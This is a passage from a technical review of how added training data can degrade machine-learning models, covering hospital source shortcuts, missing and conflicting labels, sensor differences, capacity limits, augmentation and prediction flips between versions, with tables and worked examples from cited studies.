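| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on familiar hospitals and worse on the unfamiliar one in Indiana. The amount of data and the overall prevalence stayed the same, so neither can explain the pattern. The improvement on familiar hospitals is well established, but the decline in Indiana is only suggestive, because the Indiana images included just 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for those results overlap widely.

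The Indiana results also support pooling. The network trained on all the data from both hospitals scored 0.815 there, compared with 0.725 for NIH alone and 0.756 for Mount Sinai alone. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, but a network can learn a harmful clue and still benefit from the variety of a second source.

A developer can't avoid the problem just by using data from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The researchers noticed the visible differences between the two groups of images only when they looked through them by hand.

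A carmaker's recordings could cause the same problem. If a large new batch comes from motorways, where pedestrians are rare, a detector may learn to give possible pedestrians lower scores wherever the road looks like a motorway. It would then be more likely to miss a driver who has got out of a broken-down car. The hospital experiments don't test this, and a detector that classifies each region of an image separately may depend less on the whole scene.

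### Distance as a rule for choosing sources

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) offer a different explanation, that added data can do harm by making the training set less like the data on which the model has to perform. They tested this on intensive-care records from US hospitals, not images, using models that predict whether a patient will die.

Suppose a developer wants a model for one hospital and has used up its n₁ records. The developer adds records from a second hospital until there are n in total. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the divergences of the two sources from the test data, where a divergence is a number that is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If divergences combined in proportion to each source's share, the training set as a whole would have

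δ(train, test) = (n₁/n) δ₁ + (1 − n₁/n) δ₂

If 1,500 local records have a divergence of 0.1 and outside records have a divergence of 0.5, adding 1,500 outside records raises the combined divergence to 0.3, and adding 4,500 raises it to 0.4.

For a broad family of real divergences, the mixture's divergence can be lower than this weighted average but not higher. Shen and colleagues prove that adding a source still increases the divergence if the new source is far enough from the test data. According to earlier theory, a larger divergence raises an upper bound on the model's error, but the error itself need not rise. Having more records also reduces error, and a developer can't tell in advance which effect will be larger.

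Their rule is to add the closest hospitals first. To measure closeness, they fit a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's records from the target hospital's, using both the patient data and the outcome. They then average the probability it assigns to the correct hospital across the candidate's records. An average near 0.5 means the classifier can barely tell the two hospitals' records apart, and an average near 1 means the records differ a great deal.

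In a comparison of 12 hospitals, with 1,500 training and 400 test records from each, this score weakly predicted how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another. The correlation was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Differences in the hospitals' mix of ages, sexes and races, or in their death rates, did not significantly predict it.

The rule worked at hospital 199. A model trained on the hospital's own records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three closest hospitals raised this to 0.855, while adding records from the three most distant ones lowered it to 0.826.

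Adding data from the three closest hospitals had opposite effects on the worst-served racial group at two hospitals. At hospital 443, worst-group accuracy rose from 0.583 to 0.833. At hospital 199, it fell from 0.750 to 0.500, even though the added data improved the AUC. Shen and colleagues suspect small samples, and with 400 test patients split by race, some groups must have been tiny. The results are too uncertain to show whether the rule helps or harms minorities, but they show that choosing sources to improve the average doesn't ensure improvement for the worst-served group.

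Compton and colleagues' test set included the added hospital, so adding its data brought the training data closer to the test data. The worst group still lost accuracy in many settings, which distance can't explain. Choosing sources by distance would have favored the same additions that caused these losses. A divergence compares two datasets as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the differences between sources correlate with the label, and a group that makes up 0.5% of the data has almost no effect on it.

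Which explanation applies depends on which hospitals the model will serve. If a developer adds another hospital's data to serve one familiar hospital, a sensible first check is how much the added data differs from the familiar hospital's own. If the model will serve both hospitals, the developer also has to compare how common the label is in each.

### Newer studies of breast, eye and chest images

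In the clearest recent parallel, adding data made a model worse at ranking patients within a single breast screening programme. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,997 breast examinations from Newfoundland and Labrador, of which only 149 were suspicious. To make up for the shortage, the researchers added confirmed abnormal cases from two public collections, one Chinese and the other of scanned film. All healthy examples still came from the Canadian programme, so an image's source was enough to identify every added case as abnormal.

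| Training data | AUC | Share of suspicious images found |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian programme only | 0.737 | 0.66 |
| With Chinese cases | 0.644 | 0.55 |
| With scanned-film cases | 0.640 | 0.55 |
| With both | 0.620 | 0.53 |

Every test used the same Canadian images. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a changed threshold can't explain this loss. The model could also identify an image's source almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998), even though the researchers had processed all the images the same way.

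This is stronger evidence of harm than the chest X-ray studies provide, but the design exaggerates the harm to expect in practice. The researchers kept a pretrained network frozen and trained only a final linear layer, which had little capacity to learn both Canadian and foreign signs of cancer. Each training batch also had exactly 20 abnormal images. The Chinese collection alone covers 1,775 patients, so unless the sampling favoured Canadian cases, most of those 20 must have been foreign. The Canadian cancers would then have lost most of their weight in training, which could lower the AUC even if the model learned no shortcut. The test set was also small, with about 30 suspicious examinations.

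Adding a second training source had no clear benefit or harm on average in a study of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five kinds of network on eye photographs from one or two collections and tested them on a third, unseen collection. Training on two gave an average AUC of 0.695, against 0.702 for training on one. Networks trained on both collections scored 0.034 higher than those trained on the worse collection alone, but 0.048 lower than those trained on the better one. Pooling therefore limited the harm from picking the worse source, which is useful when a developer has no labels from the new hospital and can't tell which source is better.

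The only substantial loss, 0.038, came from combining ACRIMA and ORIGA, the two collections whose glaucoma rates differ most (56% and 26%). The shortcut explanation predicts this, but there were only three possible combinations, each collection had at most 705 images, and Rahman and colleagues ran each experiment with only three random seeds.

Other researchers have tried to combine sources without teaching the network to use the source as a cue. *Beyond Pooling* (2026) compares plain pooling and random subsampling with matching, which selects comparable cases from each site. It argues that pooling and subsampling put no limit on the possible error when the number of sites is finite, whereas matching comes with a guarantee.

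*HarMoE* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four chest X-ray collections as Compton and colleagues, 873,000 images in all. Its network has a shared part that learns from every image and a small extra part for each collection, which can absorb that collection's peculiarities. After training, the method keeps only the shared part. If a collection never labelled a disease, the method treats that disease as unknown instead of absent.

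| Test collection | Seen in training? | AUC, plain pooling | AUC, HarMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | Yes | 0.822 | 0.810 |
| VinDr | No | 0.667 | 0.753 |
| Montgomery | No | 0.917 | 0.950 |

Plain pooling did slightly better on a familiar collection and worse on unfamiliar ones, the same pattern that Zech and colleagues produced by varying prevalence. HarMoE did better when trained on all four collections than on MIMIC alone, by 1.2 points on VinDr and 4 points on another outside collection. That puts the MIMIC-only version at about 0.74 on VinDr, well above plain pooling of all four. Whether the three extra collections helped or hurt therefore apparently depended on how the network learned from them.

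A related approach uses labels from only one hospital. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes networks that first learned general features from several hospitals' unlabelled X-rays. The researchers then trained a simple pneumonia classifier on one hospital's labels, so it couldn't learn that pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another. The initial training on several hospitals' X-rays improved AUC at other hospitals by about 0.095.

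These results weaken the claim that the data mixture alone determines whether a model gets worse, since a mixture that does harm under plain pooling can help under a different training method. They also count against simply adding all available data and relying on the network to learn the right cues. Luo and colleagues report AUC and a measure of overall decision quality for each test collection, but not accuracy for sick patients at the hospital where a disease is rarest. It is therefore unclear whether their method protects these patients, the group that lost accuracy most often in Compton and colleagues' experiments.

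## How added data can conflict with the old in labels, sensors and capacity

An added dataset can make a model worse even when its images contain no misleading clues to the label. Its annotators may have skipped a class that the old annotators marked, or used a different boundary between two classes. Its sensors may record the same street differently. The old and new data may also require different answers from a model that can give only one. These conflicts support the view that the mix of data determines whether adding data helps or harms. In most of the experiments, however, researchers repaired much of the damage while keeping the added data.

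### Unlabelled pedestrians become background

An object detector proposes many candidate boxes in each image and scores each one for how likely it is to contain an object. During training, a candidate that overlaps enough with a box drawn by an annotator counts as an object, and most of the others count as background. *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (Abbasi, Laurendeau and Gagné, 2020) describes how this penalises correct detections of objects that nobody annotated. If YOLO, a widely used detector, finds such an object and scores it near 1, the loss pushes the score towards 0. Faster R-CNN, another common detector, has the same problem, though it ignores candidates that partly overlap an annotated object.

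A dataset built for another purpose may not label objects that the detector needs to find. *Object Detection with a Unified Label Space from Multiple Datasets* (Zhao, Schulter and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of COCO, whose 80 classes don't include faces although many of its images show them. The paper also uses LISA-Signs, a set of driving scenes with labels for traffic signs but none for people. A carmaker that added LISA-Signs to improve sign detection would also train its detector to treat every pedestrian in those scenes as background.

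Suppose the old data has 10,000 labelled pedestrians, the new data has 5,000 unlabelled ones, and the network can't tell the two groups apart. It must then give them all the same score p. Under log loss, the usual penalty for a predicted probability, each labelled pedestrian costs −log p and each unlabelled one costs −log(1 − p), so the total is

−10,000 log p − 5,000 log(1 − p)

This is smallest when 10,000/p = 5,000/(1 − p), which gives p = 10,000/15,000, or about 0.67. Before the new data was added, the best score was 1. If the car acts only on detections that score at least 0.7, it will now ignore all of these pedestrians.

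With a lower threshold, the detector loses the hard cases first. Suppose only seven in ten image regions with a certain faint outline are half-hidden pedestrians, so the best score for them used to be 0.7. The same dilution lowers it to 0.47. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still report clearly visible pedestrians, which score 0.67, but would miss the half-hidden ones.

Average precision wouldn't reveal this, because it depends only on how the detector ranks its candidates, and in this example every pedestrian score falls by a third, so the ranking stays the same. Lowering the threshold by a third would undo the harm, but the developer would first have to notice that the scores had dropped.

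Real networks can often distinguish two datasets by their cameras or scenery. The labelling may then create a source shortcut, where the scores stay near 1 on images that resemble the old data and fall towards 0 on images that resemble the new. This would be especially dangerous if the new images came from the next city where the cars will drive. A test set drawn from the old data would show no loss.

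Abbasi and colleagues used Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, to measure the effect of missing labels. From one edition they kept only the labels for trains and five kinds of animal, and from another only those for people and five kinds of vehicle. When they merged the two, 48% of the objects had no label. They trained YOLO on this set, on the same set after software had filled in missing labels, and on a fully labelled version.

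| Average precision | All labels | 48% missing | Missing, partly filled in by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.30 | 71.32 | 72.0 |
| Bicycle | 79.00 | 69.98 | 72.1 |
| Horse | 82.51 | 18.68 | 23.7 |
| Mean of 12 classes | 77.97 | 60.25 | 64.2 |

Performance on horses fell far more than the mean did. Horses often appear with riders, so the photographs kept because they showed people probably contained many unlabelled horses. Average precision fell as well, so the damage was more than a uniform drop in confidence scores. Some of it must come from having fewer labels, though, because the merged set had only about half as many labelled objects.

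### Filling in the missing labels

Having people label the missing class is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used software instead. They trained a separate detector on each dataset's own labels, then ran each detector on the other datasets' images to produce *pseudo-labels*, which are machine-made guesses at the missing annotations. They then trained one detector on all the images. They treated confident pseudo-labels almost like real labels, treated candidates with very low scores as background, and left those in between out of the training loss.

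To test this, they removed the labels for VOC's 20 classes from COCO, trained a detector on both collections together, and measured how well it found those 20 classes in COCO images. With pseudo-labels, it scored 62.2.

They also tried a loss that only allows for missing labels without guessing them:

−log Σ p_c, summed over background and every class that the dataset does not label

p_c is the probability the detector gives to class c. For a candidate that matches no annotation, this loss penalises only the classes the annotators would have marked. It doesn't push the detector to predict background, but it also doesn't teach the detector what the object is. Two versions scored 38.4 and 36.1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the problem is the background class, because no example shows for certain that a region is background.

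Another of their experiments used only COCO, so differences between datasets in cameras or scenes could not explain the result. They removed the labels for 40 classes from half of the images and the labels for the other 40 classes from the rest. A detector trained with pseudo-labels scored 48.4, compared with 50.2 for one trained on the full labels. Pseudo-labels therefore made up for most of the missing annotation, at least on average. On a mixture of three real datasets that included LISA-Signs, a network with separate outputs for each dataset scored 59.3, and one trained with pseudo-labels scored 61.1.

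The averages may hide a weakness on hard objects. Zhao and colleagues checked the confident pseudo-labels against COCO's real ones and found that 79% were correct, but they covered only 40% of the objects. Accepting the less confident ones too would have raised coverage to 70%, but only 29% of all the accepted labels would have been correct. Detectors are more confident about large, clear objects, so the ones they miss presumably include many that are small, dark or half hidden. Leaving uncertain candidates out of the loss keeps some of these from counting as background, but not those the earlier detector missed entirely.

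In the pedestrian example, suppose pseudo-labels cover 90% of the clear pedestrians in the new data but only 10% of the half-hidden ones, and training treats the unlabeled pedestrians as background. The best score for a clear pedestrian recovers to 0.97, while scores for half-hidden ones stay 30% below their old level. A developer who checked only the clear cases would think the problem was solved. For a safety-critical class, having people label at least the difficult images would be safer.

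Medical datasets have the same gaps in their labels. *MMIS-Net for Retinal Fluid Segmentation and Detection* (2025) gives an example in which one set of abdominal scans has the pancreas labeled, while another, made for the spleen, treats it as background. The paper's network makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each structure, so one pixel can belong to several classes.

### Labels that follow different rules

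Two datasets can both have complete labels and still label the same object differently. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compares three collections of road images. Cityscapes has separate boxes for a cyclist and the bicycle. Waymo's public dataset and nuImages have a single box for both, but under different class names. Waymo has 3 classes, Cityscapes 8 and nuImages 24. A "police vehicle" in nuImages can be a car or a motorcycle in Cityscapes.

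If a developer simply merged these, the detector would train on nearly identical cyclists with different boxes and names. The calculation for missing labels applies here too. With log loss, the best score for each answer is the share of annotators who gave it, so a detector can split its confidence between two answers and reach the threshold for neither.

Kennerley and colleagues translate the labels instead. Their software trains a detector on each dataset and uses it to guess how that dataset's annotators would have labelled the images in the others. A further network combines these guesses with the original labels, which contain information that the guesses lack, such as the exact position of a small cyclist. The developer can then train on everything under one set of rules. With 3,000 images from each dataset, average precision was higher than with the target dataset alone:

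| Target dataset | Target data only | With pseudo-labelled images | With translated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 55.2 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| nuImages | 39.2 | 40.6 | 41.5 |
| Waymo | 44.6 | 45.6 | 47.9 |

These are averages over all classes, so they don't show whether cyclists, the class with the clearest conflict, gained as much as cars. Kennerley and colleagues also didn't train on the merged datasets with their original labels, so they didn't measure how much harm the conflicting labels would have done. Their results show that outside data can help once its labels agree with the target's.

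### Merging recordings from different sensors

Many self-driving cars carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a 3D cloud of points. In *Uni3D*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained lidar detectors on two public datasets at once, Waymo and nuScenes. Waymo's sensor has 64 laser beams, while the nuScenes sensor has 32 and so returns fewer points from an object at the same distance. The sensors also sit at different heights and cover different areas around the car.

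They trained a detector called Voxel-RCNN on each dataset alone and on both together, then tested each version on both datasets. The datasets have different scoring rules, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Average precision | Trained on the tested dataset alone | Both, merged directly | Both, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, vehicles | 75.08 | 66.67 | 75.26 |
| Waymo, pedestrians | 75.17 | 60.36 | 75.46 |
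| Waymo, cyclists | 65.28 | 52.03 | 65.02 |
| nuScenes, cars | 53.63 | 51.40 | 60.18 |
| nuScenes, pedestrians | 22.47 | 15.04 | 30.08 |
| nuScenes, cyclists | 10.86 | 5.40 | 14.60 |

Direct merging made every score worse on both datasets, so any developer who tested the new version would have seen the regression. Scores fell most for pedestrians and cyclists. On Waymo, the score fell by 8.4 points for vehicles, 14.8 for pedestrians and 13.3 for cyclists. On nuScenes, it fell by 4% for cars, by a third for pedestrians and by half for cyclists. This is likely because a person returns far fewer lidar points than a car, so a change in how the network processes those points does more harm.

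A second detector, PV-RCNN, lost 8.8 points on Waymo vehicles, 18.0 on pedestrians and 8.1 on cyclists, so the result doesn't depend on one design.

Zhang and colleagues corrected the differences in several steps:

- **Range.** A detector divides the space around the car into a grid. If the grid covers different areas in different datasets, the same car takes up a different share of it. Giving every dataset the same range is so important that the researchers did it even before the "direct" merge in the table. When they combined Waymo with KITTI, a German dataset that covers only the area ahead of the car, a detector without this step scored 26.93 on Waymo vehicles. Direct merging with aligned ranges scored 74.35.
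- **Origin.** They shifted the coordinates so that height zero is at road level in every dataset. This raised the Waymo scores of the merged detector to 69.40 for vehicles, 63.43 for pedestrians and 52.83 for cyclists.
- **Normalisation.** Inside a network, each layer rescales its features by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The researchers computed these two numbers separately for each dataset. The Waymo scores rose to 75.16, 74.83 and 64.68, almost the level of training on Waymo alone.
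- **Shared features and separate heads.** A further module picks out features that are useful in both datasets. A separate final part of the network, or head, then makes the predictions for each dataset, so that differing class definitions don't collide.

A made-up example shows why normalisation matters. Suppose a feature averages 10 on Waymo scenes with a standard deviation of 2, and 4 on nuScenes scenes with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 6 is then unusually low for Waymo and unusually high for nuScenes. Normalising with the pooled mean of 7 turns it into −0.3 in both cases. Separate normalisation turns it into −2 for Waymo and +2 for nuScenes, which preserves the difference for the later layers. Zhang and colleagues don't list the separate heads as their own step, so the heads may account for part of the improvement credited to normalisation.

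The corrected detector had only 4% more parameters than the original, so the merged detector's problem was not simply a lack of parameters. The labels were also broadly correct, apart from some mismatched vehicle classes. This case is harder to reconcile with the view that plenty of well-labelled data and enough capacity suffice, although a much larger network might have learned to tell the sensors apart by itself.

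A correction can also cause a regression. When Zhang and colleagues merged KITTI with nuScenes, shifting the origin improved the scores for all three nuScenes classes and slightly improved the score for KITTI's cars, but the score for KITTI's cyclists fell from 62.71 to 43.45. With PV-RCNN, it fell from 59.15 to 44.22. They suspect that one fixed shift doesn't suit every class and that classes with few examples are the most sensitive to it. A developer who checked only the car scores, or only nuScenes, would have accepted the change. Separate normalisation avoided the loss.

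The harm from an added data source also depends on the detector. Adding KITTI to Waymo lowered Voxel-RCNN's score on Waymo vehicles by 0.7 points and PV-RCNN's by 24.3. Corrected training almost eliminated both losses.

Even with every correction, adding the nuScenes recordings gave no clear benefit on Waymo. Scores there differed from those of Waymo-only training by 0.3 points or less, which could easily be chance. Adding Waymo recordings improved scores on nuScenes much more. A company that adds another fleet's recordings may therefore improve its system's results on that fleet's data but not on its own.

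### Later work on mixed sensors

*Uni2Det* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) also brought some benefit in the other direction. With the same two datasets and the same detector, it reached 76.13 on Waymo vehicles, 77.27 on pedestrians and 66.40 on cyclists, one to two points above training on Waymo alone. It uses a single head for all datasets, adjusts its normalisation towards the mean of each recording, takes a map of the area each sensor covers as input, and applies a small correction to each object's features.

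Wang and colleagues say their method guarantees an improvement from extra datasets. When they trained Voxel-RCNN on each pair of the three datasets, it scored higher on every class than when Zhang and colleagues trained it on one dataset alone. But when Wang and colleagues combined KITTI with nuScenes, their detector scored lower than Uni3D on KITTI's cyclists (68.74 against 70.20) and on nuScenes cars (58.09 against 59.25). The method also requires all datasets to use the same classes, so it doesn't resolve conflicting labels.

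Newer studies still find problems with simply merging datasets. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that detectors trained on several lidar datasets together do worse than detectors trained on each one separately. *CoIn3D* (2026) reports that simply mixing the nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft driving datasets did not improve camera-based detection.

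*CoIn3D* also tests the effect of the cameras alone by re-rendering nuScenes scenes as Waymo's arrangement of cameras would have seen them. Without adjustment for the new arrangement, the detector's mean average precision was 0.126, compared with 0.401 for the paper's corrected method. The streets and the people in them were the same, so the cameras' placement and optics must account for most of the difference. A carmaker that moves a camera in a new model year and pools the old and new recordings could run into the same conflict, though probably a milder one.

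### When two groups share one model

Labels and sensors can match perfectly and the added data can still do harm if the model is too simple to fit both groups. Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Striving for data-model efficiency*, give this kind of loss a formal definition. Let n be a list of how many training examples come from each source, and n′ another list in which no number is larger. Let R(g) be the model's average loss on group g. A *negative data externality* exists if, for some group g and some n′,

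E[R(g); n′] < E[R(g); n]

In words, the group would be better off if the developer had trained the same kind of model on less data. E is an average over many random draws of the training set, so one unlucky retraining doesn't count.

The paper's simplest example has two groups, A and B, each with one input x and one output y. In group A, y = −x − 10 plus a little noise, and x is around 10. In group B, y = −x + 10 plus noise, and x is around −10. The two lines have the same slope but different intercepts, and the model can fit only one line to the combined data.

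Trained on A alone, the model finds A's line, and its average squared error is 1, which is the noise. If the developer adds an equal number of examples from B, the best single line is y = −1.8x, assuming x has a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. This line passes near the centre of both groups but has the wrong slope, and the average squared error for A rises to 21. Adding only 100 examples from B to 1,000 from A raises A's error to about 9.7. More examples from A and B can't help, because no single line fits both groups. Letting the model use a different height for each group removes the harm completely.

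In a second example, both groups follow the same line, but B's measurements are much noisier and cover a narrower range of x. Adding a small or moderate number of examples from B makes the model worse for A. With 100,000 or more, the noise averages out and B's data helps. Training a separate model for each group would lose that benefit, so Rolf and colleagues recommend giving the noisy examples less weight. The remedy for worse performance on group A therefore depends on the cause.

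Rolf and colleagues also point out that developers can always avoid such a loss by training a second model on the better subset and using it only for the affected group. A hospital could do this because it knows where each X-ray was taken, but a car can't switch to a special model for half-hidden pedestrians, since it would first have to detect them.

Their experiments with real data all use text. When the task was to predict a five-star rating from a book review, adding reviews from another genre slightly lowered accuracy on the original genre, mostly once the model already had plenty of reviews from that genre. In online comments, the effect wasn't always smaller for larger language models. These experiments show that the effect occurs outside toy examples, but provide little evidence of its size in vision. Hong and colleagues found no such loss for any group when they enlarged their face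 recognition datasets.

When data is added, keeping the amount of training fixed can reduce accuracy much as a lack of capacity does. Kennerley and colleagues added three other datasets to BDD100K, a large set of road images, with all labels translated to match. The detector's score on BDD100K fell from 57.2 to 56.1, then rose to 57.6 when they doubled the number of training steps. They didn't train the BDD100K-only detector for twice as long, so part of the recovery may be unrelated to the added data. Still, a developer who enlarges a training set without lengthening the training shows the detector each old image fewer times, which alone can reduce accuracy.

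### Altered copies of the same images

A developer can also enlarge a training set through *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the existing images, such as crops, mirror images or versions with changed colours. This usually raises average accuracy, but earlier studies found that it can lower accuracy on individual classes by up to 20 percentage points.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, examined why augmentation can reduce accuracy on some classes. They trained a standard network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and varied the minimum size of random crops. Lowering the minimum from 60% of the image to 8% raised average accuracy from 74.65% to 76.79%, but accuracy on the 50 most harmed classes fell from 59.11% to 53.93%.

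The harm comes from overlap between classes. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but is still labeled "car", and ImageNet also has a class for wheels. The network learns to predict "car" for wheels, so accuracy on the wheel class drops even though the wheel images themselves change little.

Many of the reported losses were artefacts of the test labels. ImageNet gives each image a single label, even if it shows several objects or if two classes mean nearly the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any label that human annotators had judged plausible, the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. For the 50 classes with the largest losses, the average loss fell from 5 points to 1. With the original labels, accuracy on barn spiders fell from 63% to 47%, but with the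 better labels it was highest under the strongest augmentation.

A developer who sees a loss on a slice should check that slice's labels before attributing the loss to the added data. Some losses remain after that check. About half the confusions on the most affected classes were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and about a tenth were between unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow. Classes with fewer training images may also be more likely to be affected. ImageNet has 104 such classes, and about a fifth of them were among the most affected.

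An earlier team had tried to protect the affected classes by not augmenting them, but this lowered their accuracy to 43.02%. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced augmentation for the classes that the model wrongly predicted in their place, such as "car" for images labelled "wheel". Changing the augmentation for 50 classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 53.93% to 56.34%, while average accuracy across all classes fell by only 0.1 points. The gain recovered less than half of the accuracy that the affected classes had lost to strong augmentation.

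These results are for whole-image classification, where the label applies to the entire picture. A detector trained with a box around each object should be less affected by crops that leave the object out. It could still confuse a cyclist with a parked bicycle if many crops cut off the rider but keep the "cyclist" label.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Adding one set of data can cause several of these conflicts, and the wrong remedy can make performance worse, as happened in the attempt to protect classes by not augmenting them. The signs in the table follow from how each mechanism works, but researchers have tested only some of them. A developer can check a suspected cause by applying only its remedy, retraining a few times on the same data and seeing whether performance recovers.

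| Mechanism | Telltale sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Source shortcut | Cases that match their source's usual label improve, and the exceptions get worse | Make the label equally common in each source, or train a separate part of the network for each source and discard it afterwards |
| Missing labels | Scores for one class drop, and many apparent false alarms in the new training images are real objects | Label the class by hand, at least in difficult images; add pseudo-labels and leave uncertain regions out of the loss |
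| Conflicting label rules | Related classes, such as cyclist and bicycle, take confidence from each other, or boxes have the wrong extent | Translate all labels into one set of rules |
| Different sensors | Most classes get worse on both sources, often people more than cars | Align range and origin, and normalise features separately for each sensor |
| Too little shared capacity | Separate models do better than the shared one, however much data the developer adds | Let the model treat the groups differently where they differ |
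| Too little training | The loss shrinks when training runs longer | Increase training steps along with the data |
| Noisy added source | A small addition hurts, but a very large one helps | Give the noisy examples less weight |
| Altered copies | One class loses cases to one particular other class | Check the test labels, then alter images less in the class that attracts the errors |

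## The view that every retraining moves errors around

In all the mechanisms in that table, the new errors are caused by the added data or by how the model learns from it. On the third view, the added data may not be the cause. Two copies of the same network trained on exactly the same images disagree about individual test cases, so replacing one version with another always fixes some errors and introduces others. The developer has to control the change between versions, whatever caused it. Much of this research comes from Amazon's cloud division, and its usual examples are photo collections and voice assistants, not cars.

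### Counting flips

A negative flip is a test case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate (NFR) as

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1(old prediction = yᵢ and new prediction ≠ yᵢ)

where N is the number of test cases, yᵢ is the correct label of case i, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate.

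Suppose a new version has 4% positive flips and 3% negative flips on a test set of 100,000 images. It corrects 4,000 of the old version's errors and makes 3,000 new ones. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, which reflects only the net reduction of 1,000 errors.

Some researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right, as in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models. If the old model was right 60% of the time, the same 3% becomes 5%. The rates below are all shares of the whole test set.

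### Same data, different errors

Yan and colleagues measured flips on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The last column is calculated from the other numbers.

| What changed | Error, old → new | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run only, ImageNet | 30.24% → 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Training run only, iNaturalist | 40.69% → 41.06% | 7.77% | 7.40% |
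| Larger network, ImageNet | 30.24% → 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| Twice as many images per class, ImageNet | 28.58% → 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% |

In the first row, the error rate barely changed, but about one test image in eight changed from right to wrong or back. On iNaturalist, such changes occurred even though both runs started from the same pretrained weights. Doubling the images per class turned fewer correct predictions wrong than retraining on unchanged data did. The networks in those two rows differed in size, but that doesn't account for the result. Two copies of a much larger network, each 78.3% accurate, differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies about 5.2% negative flips. A developer who saw 4% negative flips after adding data would therefore have no reason yet to blame the data.

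The disagreement comes from randomness in the network's starting weights and in the order of the training images. Many different sets of weights fit those images about equally well but fail on different new images.

In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained 256 copies of one network on ImageNet, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices. For a given image, the copies' raw class scores scattered roughly in a bell curve. When one copy replaces another, an image flips if their scores fall on opposite sides of the boundary between two classes. Some images flipped even though the old copy had placed them far from the boundary, so retraining can also lose a confident correct answer.

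Averaging the scores of several copies, known as an ensemble, reduces the scatter. If each version is an average of m copies, the difference between the two versions' scores for one image has

mean μ₁ − μ₂ and covariance (Σ₁ + Σ₂)/m

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores over all possible runs of each version, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe the scatter around them. When both versions have the same design and data, the means are equal, and flips almost vanish as m grows. When the design differs, some flips remain however many copies the developer averages. The same reasoning applies to data. If the versions differ only in their training data, the difference that survives averaging is the effect of the data.

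Developers can't easily predict which images a model will start getting wrong after retraining. Yan and colleagues found that such images tended to have high estimated uncertainty, but so did many others.

### Adding data in small steps

Active learning means repeatedly choosing unlabelled images to label and add, as NVIDIA's engineers did with their night images. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, tracked flips through many such rounds. On CINIC-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they added 1,024 images per round and trained a new network from scratch each time. When they chose the images by the network's uncertainty, the results were:

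| Training images | Accuracy | Negative flips since the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 5,248 | 53.8% | 11.4% |
| 10,368 | 58.6% | 10.8% |
| 15,488 | 61.5% | 10.3% |
| 20,608 | 63.5% | 10.1% |

Between the last two rows, accuracy rose by about 0.4 points per round. Each round therefore turned about 10% of the test cases from right to wrong and slightly more from wrong to right. By then, the new images made up only about 5% of the training set, so chance in retraining is more likely than they are to have caused most of these changes. Benkert and colleagues did not retrain without the new images, however, so their figures can't confirm this.

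Higher accuracy did not always mean fewer flips. When the researchers added training data, accuracy rose on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, but flips became rarer on CIFAR-10 and more common on CIFAR-100. Flips also rose when the researchers made some classes scarce in the training data and common in the test data. They suggest that when a class has few images, each new one can move the boundary further. If so, predictions on rare cases, such as half-hidden pedestrians, would be especially likely to change from one version to the next.

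RoSE is a method that reduced flips by changing which images were added to the training set. It picks from images whose predicted label changed since the last round and whose new label is probably wrong. At 20,608 training images, it raised accuracy from 63.5% to 64.6% and cut flips from 10.1% to 8.9%. It did not help with every selection rule, but the result gives some support to the view that better-chosen data reduces regressions.

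The pattern also appears in language systems. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) enlarged by a quarter the training set of a program that interprets spoken-style requests. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, but 3% of the requests went from being interpreted correctly to incorrectly. These made up a fifth of the new version's errors.

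### Training the new version to stay close to the old

Yan and colleagues proposed a method called focal distillation, which adds a second term to the training loss:

Σ [α + β · 1(old model is right on image i)] · D(new outputs, old outputs)

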